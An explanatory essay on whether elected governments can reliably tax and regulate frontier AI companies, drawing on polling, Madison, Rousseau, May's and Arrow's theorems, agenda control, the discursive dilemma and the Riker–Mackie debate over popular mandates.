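# Whether elected governments can reliably tax and regulate AI companies

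## What it would mean to tax and regulate AI companies reliably

Public support for taxing and regulating artificial intelligence (AI) companies goes well beyond what the law now does, especially in the United States. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,320 US adults in June and July of that year, found that 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said it had done too much. Data for Progress, a progressive pollster, found that 74% of voters favoured a tax on AI companies if the money went to retraining displaced workers, and 59% if it went to a universal basic income. AI companies pay the same federal taxes as other corporations, and no general federal statute governs how they build and release their models.

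The gap may close with time. Legislatures are slow, and many people who tell pollsters what they think about AI would not change their vote over it. But the gap may also have lasting causes, which political theorists were debating long before computers existed. They disagreed about whether a majority has a will that a government could carry out, whether a small and wealthy group can block it, and whether anyone should want the majority to have its way.

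### The companies, the taxes and the rules

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The term excludes chipmakers, data centre owners and the thousands of firms that build products on someone else's model. Lawmakers who want to regulate only the frontier have mostly defined it by the amount of computation used to train a model. California's 2025 law on frontier models set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25, a tenth as many.

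Governments can tax such a company on several bases, which raise very different sums. Take an imaginary firm that brings in $10 billion a year and spends $12 billion. A tax on profits collects nothing from it, while a 3% tax on revenue collects $300 million. A token tax, a levy on the units of text or data that a model processes or produces, rises with use, whatever the firm earns per unit. Many economists would rather tax economic rent, meaning income above what it takes to keep a firm in its present business, because in principle such a tax gives the firm no reason to do less of anything, but that rent is hard to measure. A more drastic proposal would force AI companies to hand half their stock to a public wealth fund. In *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, Stanciuc (2026) described a survey in which that share supported the idea.

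Regulation covers an equally wide range. A law can require a company to publish its safety plans and report accidents, to test a model before release, or to obtain a licence. It can also ban particular uses, or make the company pay for the harm it causes without restricting its conduct. Almost any government can check whether a company has published a document, but refusing a licence on good grounds requires officials who can judge how dangerous an unreleased model is, and most people with that skill work for the companies.

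### Four tests of reliability

A government can reliably tax and regulate AI companies if measures that the public supports usually pass four tests, so one successful law would not be enough to show that it can.

- Enactment: the legislature passes the measure with its substance intact. A licensing bill that leaves committee as a voluntary code fails.
- Durability: the measure survives later pressure, such as a lawsuit, a change of government, a campaign for exemptions, or pre-emption (the overriding of state or local law by federal law).
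- Enforcement: officials apply the rule to companies that break it, or the tax collects about what it should, given what the companies actually do.
- Correction: when the measure turns out to miss its target or do damage, the legislature or the agency finds out and repairs it.

It is hard to make a law both durable and easy to correct, because if the legislature can easily fix it, the industry can also easily have it gutted. The two kinds of amendment may look alike from outside. A legislature that raises a computation threshold, for example, may be sparing university laboratories pointless paperwork or letting one large company out of its duties. To tell the difference, someone has to check who gained from the change and whether the law still serves its original purpose.

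The tests also don't settle whether a measure is wise. A legislature that enacts a popular but foolish tax passes the test of enactment, and the tax's foolishness counts against the legislature only under the test of correction. Some of the theorists discussed below would think this far too generous to majorities.

### From a vote to a company's conduct

Suppose a voter wants AI companies to let outsiders test their models before release. She can't vote for that policy directly, only for a candidate who holds positions on many other subjects and may have said nothing about AI. Parties are supposed to help by standing for recognisable programmes, but they hardly do so yet on AI. In an Associated Press poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), few Americans thought either major party had an advantage in handling AI.

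The winning candidates then have to agree on a bill, get it through committees and, in the United States, through two chambers and past the president. The law will say something like "adequate testing", and an agency will decide what is adequate, hire people to check, and choose which cases to pursue. A company that dislikes the result can go to court, where judges may strike down the rule, narrow it or delay it for years. The company can then comply, comply only on paper, release the product somewhere else, or reorganise so that the rule no longer applies to it. Its response affects voters, who may or may not connect it with how they voted last time when they vote again.

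Sceptics have four main reasons to expect this chain to fail, and they place the failure at different links.

Some doubt that there is a single public will for elected governments to carry out. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of rules that combine many people's preferences into one decision or ranking, contains proofs that votes need not add up to such a will. On this view, the problem arises between the voters and the legislature, before any lobbying takes place.

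Scholars of interest groups argue that voters lose control of policy in the legislature and the agency. In their account, companies follow every clause because they have a great deal at stake, while individual voters have little at stake and follow almost nothing. A large majority can therefore, they argue, win an election and still fail to pass its bill, or pass the bill and lose in the rule-making that follows.

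Ministers may also drop a measure without being lobbied if they expect an AI company to respond by leaving or slowing its spending. Governments want investment, tax revenue and advanced technology, and they increasingly use the models themselves. Political scientists call this kind of company influence structural power. It is hard to observe because its main effect is to keep bills from being introduced.

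The remaining doubt is that a regulator could abuse its power. An agency that can withhold a licence from an AI company can also threaten to do so to obtain favours, punish a critic or get hold of the technology. People who hold this view fear that enactment and enforcement would succeed on paper but correction would fail, because the public would be unable to control the regulator.

### Madison on faction

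James Madison dealt with several of these worries in *The Federalist No. 10*, published on 22 November 1787 during the campaign to ratify the US Constitution. He defined a faction as a number of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, who share a passion or interest that runs against the rights of other citizens or the lasting interests of the whole community. Both a dozen companies and two thirds of the electorate can therefore be a faction.

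Madison saw two ways to deal with faction, removing its causes or controlling its effects. Removing the causes would mean abolishing liberty, which he thought worse than faction, or giving everyone the same opinions and interests, which he thought impossible. People differ in their abilities, so they acquire different property and want different things from the law. Creditors and debtors, landowners and manufacturers would always make opposing demands, and he thought the main work of a modern legislature was to settle them. Taxation was his strongest example. He argued that dividing the burden among kinds of property requires strict impartiality, but that a ruling party is more tempted to be unfair in tax law than in any other, because its own members save every extra shilling the minority pays.

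That leaves the effects of faction. Madison was brief and rather confident about minority factions, because the majority can vote them down. A minority might obstruct the administration and throw society into turmoil, but it could not carry out its designs under constitutional forms. Majority factions worried him much more, because they can use the vote to get their way and can't be outvoted. When he wrote, people were complaining that state governments decided matters by what he called "the superior force of an interested and overbearing majority".

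Madison's remedy was a large republic. Citizens of a republic elect representatives instead of deciding everything in an assembly, and Madison hoped that these representatives would see past passing moods, though he admitted that they might win office by intrigue and then betray the people. He thought a large country was more likely to elect good representatives, because it has more good candidates for each seat and a large electorate is harder to deceive than a small one. A large country also contains more kinds of interest. One trade or sect may form a majority in a small state and oppress the rest, but a majority across a continent has to be a coalition of groups that want different things. Such groups are less likely to share a motive for injustice, or to discover that they share it and act together.

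Madison was confident that a majority could outvote a minority interest, but AI companies, which look like a textbook minority interest, may be able to avoid such a vote. He conceded that a minority could obstruct government, and obstruction is enough for a company that is content with existing law. A large republic does not help either, because the variety of interests that keeps an unjust majority from forming also hinders a just one. People scattered across a large country have as much trouble acting together to demand safety testing as they would to confiscate their neighbours' farms.

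Madison would probably have suspected that a majority demanding half of the AI companies' stock was a faction, since he named the abolition of debts and the equal division of property among the wicked projects that a large republic would hold back. A supporter could answer that the companies built their models on everyone's writing and that a share for everyone violates no one's rights. Madison's definition of a faction cannot settle this, because it depends on whether a demand invades rights or harms the community, and people who disagree about property will disagree about that too.

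### Rousseau's general will

Madison's definition assumes that a community has lasting interests which a majority can get wrong. The Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau had built a theory of legitimate government on the same assumption 25 years earlier, in *The Social Contract* (1762). He distinguished the general will, which concerns only the common interest, from the will of all, which is the sum of private wants. He suggested that the general will is what remains of the private wills after the pluses and minuses that cancel each other are removed, but nobody has made that calculation precise.

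The general will can therefore differ from what people say they want. In Rousseau's account, the people always want their own good, but they do not always see it, and others can deceive them. When citizens vote on a law, they should ask whether it serves the common interest, and a citizen who is outvoted should conclude that he was mistaken. This works only if the majority is trying to answer that question. Otherwise, as Williams (2014) summarises the doctrine in *Book II*, the vote only adds up particular wills, and the people lose their claim to be sovereign.

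Rousseau and Madison are closer on faction than their reputations suggest. Rousseau wanted no organised groups between the citizen and the state, because members vote for their group's interest and individual differences no longer cancel out. If groups must exist, he wrote, there should be many of them, roughly equal. This resembles Madison's large republic, although Rousseau preferred small states. They disagree about representation. Madison expected elected representatives to improve on the public's first thoughts, while Rousseau held that no one can represent another's will and that the English were free only on the day they elected a parliament.

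The general will is a demanding standard for AI policy, and there is no way to measure it. A survey in which 68% say "too little" records the will of all. Some of those people may fear for their jobs, some may dislike a nearby data centre, and others may worry about humanity's survival. Counting their answers cannot establish whether those answers also point to the common interest. Legislatures have to decide without knowing this, so they need a procedure, and nearly all of them count votes.

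### Majority rule between two options

A more modest defence of majorities gives up the claim that they find the common good and looks only at the fairness of the count. The American mathematician Kenneth May supplied it in 1952. Suppose a group must choose between two options, say a token tax and no token tax. Write each person's vote as 1 for the tax, −1 against it and 0 for an abstention. A voting rule takes any list of such votes and returns 1, −1 or 0, where 0 now means a tie. Simple majority rule adds the votes up and returns the sign of the total. May asked which rules satisfy four conditions:

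- Decisiveness: the rule gives exactly one result for every possible list of votes, with a tie as one of the permitted results.
- Anonymity: only the numbers matter, so that if two people swap votes the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: the rule favours neither option, so that if everyone reverses their vote the result reverses too.
- Positive responsiveness: if the result is a tie or a win for an option, and one person then moves towards that option while nobody else changes, that option wins.

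Simple majority rule meets all four, and May proved that no other rule does.

The proof starts with seven legislators, three for the tax, three against and one abstaining. Suppose a rule declares the tax the winner. If every vote is reversed, the tax must lose, by neutrality. But the count is still three, three and one, so by anonymity the result must stay the same. This is a contradiction, and the same reasoning rules out a win for the other side, so the rule must call a tie. If the abstainer then votes for the tax, it wins four to three by positive responsiveness, and it still wins if more legislators switch to its side. Any lead for the tax, in a group of any size, can be built from a tie in this way, one vote at a time, so the tax wins whenever it leads. By neutrality, the same holds for the other side.

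Weisstein, in *May's Theorem*, shortens May's conditions to "anonymous, dual, and monotonic", where dual means neutral. If monotonic means only that extra support never hurts an option, these conditions are too weak once ties are possible, because a useless rule that always declares a tie would meet all three. May's condition of positive responsiveness excludes that rule by requiring that a single change of mind break a tie.

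Real institutions depart from these conditions, often on purpose. Most bills in the US Senate need 60 votes out of 100 to end debate, so an AI bill with 55 supporters and 45 opponents leaves the law as it was. This rule breaks neutrality by favouring existing law. European Union tax measures generally require every member state to agree, which favours existing law even more. Constitutions that protect property or speech also treat some options worse than others by design. Madison might have defended such rules, since someone who fears majority faction has no reason to accept neutrality. May's theorem supports majority rule only for people who already want an even-handed rule, and majority rule gives a mild preference the same weight as a strong one.

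The theorem is also limited to two options. *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule* (Goodin and List, 2004) extends it to more, provided each voter names one option and reveals nothing else. Plurality rule, under which the option with the most votes wins, is then the only rule with properties like May's. But the ballots don't record second choices, and the winner may be far short of a majority. The top choice in a poll can also fall short of a majority when there are many options. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), respondents could choose as many as they liked of seven ideas, and the most popular, a tax on AI companies and data centres to pay every American a dividend, drew 39.9%.

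A legislature choosing among a tax on AI profits, a licensing law and the current law can vote on the options two at a time. May's theorem supports the majority's choice in each of the three votes, but it doesn't guarantee that the results will agree on a winner.

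## Why majority votes may not add up to one public will

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, found that majority votes can contradict one another even when every voter is consistent. Suppose a legislature must choose among federal licensing of frontier AI models (L), separate rules in each state (S) and no new rules (N). Its members belong to three blocs of equal size, each with a ranking of these options that a sensible person could hold.

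| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing bloc | L | S | N |
| States bloc | S | N | L |
| No-rules bloc | N | L | S |

The licensing bloc wants strict federal licensing but prefers state rules to no rules. The states bloc wants each state to try its own rules, and it prefers no rules to a federal licence, which it fears would shut out new firms. The no-rules bloc wants to leave the companies alone, but if there must be rules, it prefers one federal regulator to fifty state regulators.

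L beats S because the licensing and no-rules blocs prefer it, and S beats N because the licensing and states blocs prefer it. But N beats L, because the states and no-rules blocs prefer it. A person who preferred L to S and S to N would normally prefer L to N as well. This pattern in the votes is called a majority cycle, and it means that whichever option the legislature adopts, two thirds of its members would prefer one particular alternative.

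Majority preferences can form a cycle even when the majorities are large. In a cycle of three options, each person with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three majority preferences, so the three majorities can't all exceed two thirds. Longer cycles allow larger majorities. If ten equal blocs rank ten options by starting at different places on the same circular list, each option beats the next with 90% of the vote.

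### The order of the votes

Legislatures usually vote on options two at a time and keep the winner. Suppose everyone votes sincerely and the chair puts N against L, with the winner to face S. N beats L, and then S beats N. The same members would pass a different law if the chair changed the order. If L and S meet first, L wins and then loses to N. If S and N meet first, S wins and then loses to L. The option held back until last wins every time, so the chair determines the result through agenda control, the power to decide which options come to a vote and in what order.

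The members may anticipate the final vote. In the chair's original order, they know that S will beat N in that vote but lose to L, so a vote for N in the opening round is in effect a vote for S. The no-rules bloc likes S least, so it votes for L over its own favourite, N, and L wins. Foresight changes the result, but the chair can still control it by choosing the order. When members look ahead, S wins if the chair saves N for the final vote, and N wins if the chair saves L.

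### Arrow's theorem

A rule other than voting on pairs might do better. Earlier writers had looked for one by studying voting rules one at a time. In his 1950 paper *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, the American economist Kenneth Arrow instead listed the conditions a good rule should meet and asked whether any rule could meet them all. He expanded the argument in his 1951 book, *Social Choice and Individual Values*, and restated the conditions in its second edition in 1963. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives them in their now standard form.

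Let X be a set of options and let a finite number of people, 1 to n, rank them. Write x Rᵢ y if person i likes x at least as much as y, and x Pᵢ y if person i strictly prefers x. A ranking has to compare every pair of options, and it has to be transitive, which means that if x is at least as good as y and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Ties are fine. A profile is a list of everyone's rankings, (R₁, …, Rₙ). The rule f takes a profile and returns a social preference R, whose strict part is P. Arrow's conditions are these:

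- Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever people happen to prefer. In symbols, the domain of f includes every list (R₁, …, Rₙ) of rankings of X.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking and never a cycle. In symbols, R = f(R₁, …, Rₙ) compares every pair and is transitive, for every profile in the domain.
- Weak Pareto, or unanimity: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the social ranking puts x above y. In symbols, if x Pᵢ y for every i, then x P y.
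- Non-dictatorship: nobody's strict preferences prevail in every case. In symbols, there is no person d such that, for all x and y and every profile, x P_d y implies x P y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the social ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y. In symbols, if Rᵢ and Rᵢ* agree on x and y for every i, then f(R₁, …, Rₙ) and f(R₁*, …, Rₙ*) agree on x and y.

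Arrow's theorem shows that when there are at least three options, no voting rule satisfies all five of Arrow's conditions. Majority voting on pairs of options fails only social ordering, which requires a consistent group ranking, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such a cycle needs at least three options, which is why simple majority rule does so well in May's theorem, where there are only two.

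The 1950 paper had two conditions in place of unanimity. An option must never fall in the social ranking because people come to like it more, and no social preference can be fixed regardless of what people want. Arrow showed that these two conditions, together with independence, imply unanimity.

### Why the theorem is true

*Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) includes a proof that starts with any rule satisfying the other four conditions and shows that one voter is a dictator. The proof uses three options, a, b and c.

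Suppose every voter ranks option b either first or last. Then the social ranking must also put b first or last, even if the voters split evenly. Otherwise, some other option a would rank at least as high as b, and a third option c would rank no higher than b. Now let every voter who doesn't already rank c above a move it there. They can do this without changing how they compare b with a or c, because b stays at one end of each voter's ranking. By independence, the social ranking still puts a at least level with b, and b at least level with c, so a must be at least level with c. But every voter now prefers c to a, so unanimity requires the social ranking to put c above a, which is a contradiction.

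Next, suppose every voter ranks b last. By unanimity, b is also last in the social ranking. One by one, the voters then move b to the top of their own rankings. Once they all have, b must be first in the social ranking, so some voter, whom we can call Vera, must make the move that first lifts it from last place. Because every voter always ranks b either first or last, Vera's move must take b straight from last place to first in the social ranking.

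Vera can now decide society's ranking of a and c on her own. Suppose she ranks a above b and b above c. The voters who moved b before her keep it at the top, those after her keep it at the bottom, and all of them may rank a and c in either order. Everyone compares a with b just as they did before Vera's move, when b was socially last, so society must rank a above b. Everyone compares b with c just as they did after her move, when b was socially first, so society must rank b above c. By transitivity, society ranks a above c. This holds however the other voters rank a and c, and by independence it doesn't depend on where anyone ranks b. The same reasoning shows that society ranks c above a if Vera does.

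Only the pairs that include b remain. Repeating the argument with c in the role of b shows that some voter dictates the order of a and b. That voter must be Vera, because b moved above a in the social ranking when only she changed her ranking, which could not have happened if someone else dictated the pair. The same reasoning applies to b and c, so Vera is a dictator.

With three voters, three options and no ties in voters' rankings, there are more than 10^168 ways to assign a social ranking to each combination of voters' rankings. D'Antoni (2024), in *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, found that only eight satisfy independence and unanimity. These eight rules differ only in which voters get their way when the other two both oppose them. If none does, the rule is majority voting. If exactly one does, that voter is a dictator (three rules). If two do, the remaining voter loses every disagreement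 (three rules). If all three do, the minority always wins. For each of the five non-dictatorial rules, D'Antoni found a combination of voters' rankings that produces a cycle.

### What Arrow did not prove

Arrow wrote that the paradox "need not occur". He proved that every rule of the kind he described fails for some set of preferences, which leaves open whether people hold such preferences. If more than half of a legislature shares one ranking of L, S and N, majority voting returns that ranking. Arrow did think that recent Congresses had produced a clear case of the paradox when they considered three options for federal aid to schools: no aid, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and church schools. To establish a cycle in AI policy, someone would have to find out how people rank at least three options against each other. Polls about one policy at a time cannot show whether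 a cycle exists.

Starr and Kravitz (2009) point out in *Salvaging Majority Rule* that a group can also drop any one of four conditions and find a rule that meets the rest (they take social ordering for granted). If the group drops non-dictatorship, it can appoint a king. If it drops unanimity, it can write a fixed ranking into the constitution. If it can count on voters having only certain kinds of preferences, majority voting may be enough. If it drops independence, it can use the Borda count, in which each voter gives the most points to her first choice, fewer to her second, and so on.

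The Borda count never produces a cycle, but an option that can't win may still affect who does. In an example of Arrow's, two voters rank four candidates x, y, z, w and a third ranks them z, w, x, y. With four points for first place and one for last, x beats z by 10 points to 8. If y, whom all three voters ranked below x, withdraws, first place is worth three points and x and z tie at 7 each.

Voters can exploit this by putting a strong rival at the bottom of their ballots. When someone raised this objection, Jean-Charles de Borda reportedly replied that he meant his method for honest people. But other voting rules have the same problem. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that it affects every rule that picks a single winner from ranked ballots without using chance, provided at least three options can win and no one voter always decides the result. Under any such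 rule, a voter will sometimes get a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking. The no-rules bloc misreported its ranking when it voted for licensing. A legislator's recorded vote is therefore imperfect evidence of what she wants.

Arrow's framework also leaves out how strongly people feel. The states bloc might barely care whether it gets N or L, while the licensing bloc thinks the difference is a matter of life and death, and the rule would treat them the same. Arrow left out strength of feeling because he saw no meaningful way to add one person's satisfaction to another's. The economist Amartya Sen later showed that measuring how strongly each person feels does not help unless the measurements can be compared between people.

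Grades are a more modest way to collect extra information. Suppose each bloc grades the options excellent, good, acceptable or bad:

| Bloc | L | S | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing bloc | excellent | acceptable | bad |
| States bloc | bad | excellent | acceptable |
| No-rules bloc | good | bad | excellent |
| Median grade | good | acceptable | acceptable |

The rankings are the same as before, yet licensing now wins. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, ranking options by their median grade satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions rewritten for grades, and Arrow acknowledged late in life that his theorem had not covered this possibility. But voters have to mean roughly the same thing by "good". If they may apply very different standards, a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

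Majority voting still compares well with other voting rules. *On the Robustness of Majority Rule and Rule by Consensus* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1998) proved that it avoids cycles over a wider class of possible preferences than any other rule that respects unanimity and treats voters and options equally. Whether a legislature's majority votes cycle therefore depends heavily on the kinds of disagreement its members have.

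### Disagreements about how much

Suppose five legislators are voting only on the rate of a tax on AI companies' revenue, and their favourite rates are 0%, 1%, 3%, 5% and 10%. Each likes a rate less the further it is above or below her favourite. Such preferences are called single-peaked because a graph of them has one peak. The median favourite, 3%, beats every other rate in a head-to-head majority vote. The legislators who want 0%, 1% and 3% prefer it to any higher rate, and those who want 3%, 5% and 10% prefer it to any lower rate.

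Duncan Black, a Scottish economist, proved in 1948 that if an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences along the same line, majority voting produces a consistent ranking with the median voter's favourite at the top. Controlling the agenda then gives much less power, because the median option wins whenever it comes to a vote, provided that someone can propose it. A company also gains nothing by persuading the legislator who wants 1% to want 0%, since the median stays at 3%. To lower the median, it has to persuade someone who wants at least 3% to want less than 3%.

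Condorcet's three blocs don't fit on any such line. If preferences over three options are single-peaked, no one ranks the middle option last. But the states bloc ranks L last, the no-rules bloc ranks S last and the licensing bloc ranks N last, so whichever option is in the middle, one bloc ranks it last. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow’s Theorem*, reaches the same conclusion from Black's theorem, which implies that single-peaked preferences could not have produced the cycle.

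Majority votes can cycle even when the choice is a single number, such as a tax rate. A legislator might prefer either 0% or 10% to a 3% tax, which she thinks would drive companies away but raise too little to pay for anything. Her preferences then have two peaks. Majorities can still rank the options consistently when some voters have preferences like hers. In simulations by the political scientist Richard Niemi, a consistent majority ranking became more likely as the share of voters with single-peaked preferences rose, a result that *Partial Single-Peakedness* later set out to explain.

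### More than one dimension

AI bills rarely concern just one number. If a bill also sets a second, such as how many days a model must be tested before release, each legislator's favourite combination is a point on a plane. Suppose that, of any two proposals, she prefers the one closer to that point.

Charles Plott, an American economist, showed in 1967 how rarely one point then beats or ties all the others. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) restates his condition in terms of median lines, which have no more than half the voters' favourite points on either side. With an odd number of voters, an unbeaten point exists only if every median line passes through it. Three legislators meet this condition if their favourites lie on one straight line, and the middle favourite wins. If their favourites form a triangle, the three sides are median lines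 with no point in common, and every proposal loses to some other proposal. With more legislators, their favourites would have to balance around a centre so exactly that a small change in one person's views could upset the balance.

Without such a point, a series of majority votes can move policy far from where it started. Imagine that Ames wants $40 billion in tax revenue and 40 days of testing, Bell wants $80 billion and 40 days, and Cruz wants $40 billion and 80 days. Current law provides for $50 billion and 50 days, and each legislator gives equal weight to a $1 billion change in revenue and a one-day change in testing. An agenda setter makes three proposals, each against the winner of the last vote. The numbers below are each option's distance from each legislator's favourite point, so smaller is better.

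| Proposal | Ames | Bell | Cruz | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current law: $50 billion, 50 days | 14.1 | 31.6 | 31.6 | |
| $69 billion, 69 days | 41.0 | 31.0 | 31.0 | Bell, Cruz |
| $69 billion, 12 days | 40.3 | 30.1 | 73.9 | Ames, Bell |
| No tax, 40 days | 40.0 | 80.0 | 56.6 | Ames, Cruz |

After three majority votes the tax is gone, though nobody wanted to raise less than $40 billion. All three legislators would have been better off under the original law.

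In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), Richard McKelvey proved that examples like this are the normal case when preferences depend on distance. If no unbeaten point exists, a chain of majority votes leads from any point on the plane to any other. Norman Schofield published a related result in 1978 for preferences that vary smoothly but need not depend on distance. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), McKelvey extended his result to a very wide class of preferences and confirmed that an agenda setter could generally reach even outcomes that are worse for every voter than some alternative.

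To succeed, though, such an agenda setter has to know everyone's preferences. The legislators have to act on tiny differences, as Ames did in giving up the tax to get from a distance of 40.3 to one of 40.0. They also have to vote sincerely at each step, without considering where the agenda leads. As Feld and colleagues note, parliamentary procedure in Britain and America normally puts existing law to the vote last. Under that procedure, Ames, Bell and Cruz would unanimously reject the final proposal, and the agenda setter could get only something that beats current law directly.

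Feld and colleagues also found that moving outward from the centre of opinion is harder than moving towards it. They measured this with the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line. When the yolk is small, voters' favourite policies are close to the balance that Plott described, and an agenda setter who wants an extreme result needs a long series of proposals that swing back and forth across the plane, which few legislatures would tolerate. The theorems are therefore most worrying where opinion has no clear centre and one committee controls what comes to the floor.

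### Sharing out the money

Taxing AI companies also means deciding who gets the money. Take the $300 million that a 3% tax would collect from the imaginary firm with $10 billion in revenue. Suppose displaced workers, households in general and towns that host data centres each control a third of the votes, and each group wants as much of the money as possible. The workers and households might agree to take $150 million each, leaving the towns nothing. The towns can then offer the households $200 million and keep $100 million for themselves, which passes with the votes of both. The workers respond by offering the towns $200 million and keeping $100 million. That plan loses to the original split, because the workers and households both gain by going back to it.

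Any other division could also have been outvoted. Some group always receives at least a third of the money, and the other two can vote to split part of that share between themselves. For example, an equal split of 100 each loses to (150, 150, 0). Because money comes in whole cents, there are finitely many divisions, so a series of winning counter-offers must eventually return to one that has already lost. Majority voting over a fixed sum therefore always contains a cycle when each group cares only about its own share.

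This is a fault in majority voting rather than an instance of Arrow's theorem. Arrow observed that when everyone simply wants more of one good, there is a consistent social ranking of the divisions. A legislature could, for example, rank them by how equal they are, or adopt a formula for the shares. But some majority of groups would always gain from a different formula and has the votes to adopt it. The formula lasts only if something stops that majority, such as a constitutional rule, a crowded legislative calendar or the groups' belief that reopening the question could leave them with nothing.

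### Agreeing on the reasons but not the conclusion

Majorities can contradict themselves on questions of fact and judgment, as well as on what they want. Suppose three legislators agree that a special levy on AI companies is justified if and only if the companies' profits are excessive and the government can collect the levy.

| Legislator | Profits are excessive | A levy can be collected | The levy is justified |
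|---|---|---|---|
| Diaz | yes | yes | yes |
| Evans | yes | no | no |
| Ford | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

All three are consistent, yet together they accept both premises and reject the conclusion that follows from them, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. In 1986 Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager studied group decisions of this kind in courts, and in 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved a general result similar to Arrow's. They showed that when propositions depend on one another in this way, no rule can accept every combination of consistent individual opinions, treat all people alike, treat all propositions alike and always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments.

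A legislature can avoid contradiction by voting only on the premises, in which case the levy passes, or only on the levy, in which case it fails. A chair who supports the levy would therefore ask for findings on profits and collection first, while an opponent would call for a single vote on the bill. Even if earlier votes are binding, the legislature can reach a conclusion that most members reject. If it votes down the levy and then finds that profits are excessive, it must conclude that it can't collect the levy, although two of its three members think it can. *The Condorcet set* treats this as a general feature of linked decisions, in which the order of the votes can affect the result whenever majority voting on each question separately would be inconsistent.

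The more premises a policy depends on, the further support for it can fall below support for each premise. Suppose a policy makes sense only if three things are true, and 80% of the public believes each of them. If a different 20% rejects each premise, 60% reject one of the three, and only 40% support the policy.

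## Whether the theorems discredit the idea of a popular mandate

A party that wins an election after promising to tax AI companies will usually claim a mandate, meaning that the people have told it to do so. The American political scientist William Riker argued in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that the people cannot give such an instruction through an election.

### Riker's argument

Riker used "populism" for the belief that the public has a will, that voting reveals it and that governments should carry it out. He pointed out that reasonable voting rules can pick different winners from the same preferences. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2014), in *Empirical social choice*, recounts one of his examples, in which scientists ranked possible spacecraft trajectories. Four voting rules were applied to their rankings. Two picked one set of trajectories and two picked another, while plurality rule would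 have picked a third. Arrow's theorem rules out a perfect rule that could settle the matter, so Riker concluded that a result depends on the rule as well as the voters.

Riker argued that even if a country adopted one rule and agreed to call its winner the people's choice, some voters might have misreported their preferences and whoever set the agenda might have steered the rest, and nobody could tell from the count whether this had happened. He therefore called even honest results meaningless, "because they cannot be distinguished from manipulated ones". The economist Bryan Caplan attacks this passage in *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy*. Ingham's *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control* (2013) opens with Riker's claim that populism fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty".

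Riker still defended elections, because voters can use them to remove officials. He called election results arbitrary, but as Dowding (2006) explains in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, he meant only that they need not reflect what voters sincerely want. Corrupt or incompetent officials may still lose more often than others, which is enough to give officials a reason to behave well. They would have no such reason if results were random, because their conduct would not affect their chances of keeping their seats.

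On this view, a new government may have the legal right to propose a 3% levy on AI companies' revenue, and it can argue that the levy is fair and useful, but it can't answer its critics by claiming a popular mandate. This would matter in Britain, where by convention the House of Lords does not vote down bills that carry out promises in the governing party's manifesto.

The same argument would also work against the companies. If voters later elected a party that promised to repeal the levy, that result would be no more an instruction than the first one was. The companies also couldn't present their sales as a truer expression of what people want. Dowding observes that someone who buys beer instead of champagne shows only what she prefers given her budget, so purchases, like votes, are choices made under constraints.

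### Mackie and the politics of slavery

Theorems can show only that manipulation is possible. To argue that it is common, Riker drew on a good deal of history. The political theorist Gerry Mackie re-examined that history in *Democracy Defended* (2003), including Riker's account of how slavery split American politics before the Civil War. As Mackie summarises that account, leading Democrats kept slavery off the national agenda after 1820, and their main dispute with the weaker Whigs was over economic questions. Northern Whigs then looked for an issue that would divide the Democrats and found it in slavery. Riker called such manoeuvres "heresthetic", the art of winning by changing the choices people face without changing their opinions.

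In 1846 President James Polk asked Congress for money to acquire land from Mexico, and northern Democrats in the House proposed an amendment, known as the Wilmot Proviso, to ban slavery there. Riker saw a majority cycle among three options: no money, money without the ban, and money with it. Mackie's chapter *Unmanipulating the manipulation* traces this cycle to Riker's misreading of a vote in the congressional record. There is no cycle when the vote is read correctly.

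Riker's most ambitious example was the presidential election of 1860. Abraham Lincoln won about 40% of the popular vote against Stephen Douglas, John Bell and John Breckinridge, and a majority in the electoral college. Riker estimated how voters would have ranked the four men. His estimates contained a cycle among the top three and gave different winners under different rules. Mackie rejected this analysis in *Antebellum politics concluded*. He found that Douglas wins under five different rules, including head-to-head votes, the Borda count and a run-off, and that four of the five produce the same full ranking, with Lincoln second.

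Tabarrok and Spector (1999), in *Would the Borda Count Have Avoided the Civil War?*, had already tried a much wider range of voting rules, using both Riker's estimates and the average of several historians' estimates. They concluded that Douglas would have beaten Lincoln one on one and won under many other rules, though Bell might have won under some.

For Riker, the 1860 election shows that the winner depends on the voting rule. Mackie answers that most rules agree on the winner, and that democrats have no duty to defend an electoral college designed to restrain majorities. Both had to guess voters' second choices, because no polls recorded them. Even if Mackie is right, the case supports Riker on a narrower point. On Mackie's account, the electoral college elected Lincoln although most voters preferred Douglas to him, so anyone who read the result as the majority's choice between the two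 was wrong.

Mackie went through all of Riker's cases and concluded that nobody had shown a successful manipulation of the agenda. Dowding admires the scholarship but mentions a case that Mackie set aside as distasteful. In the 1970s Charles Plott and Michael Levine influenced which planes a flying club bought by designing the agenda for its vote. Dowding thinks they succeeded because they knew more than the other members, which suggests that manipulation is easier in a small group with inattentive members than in a legislature of professionals.

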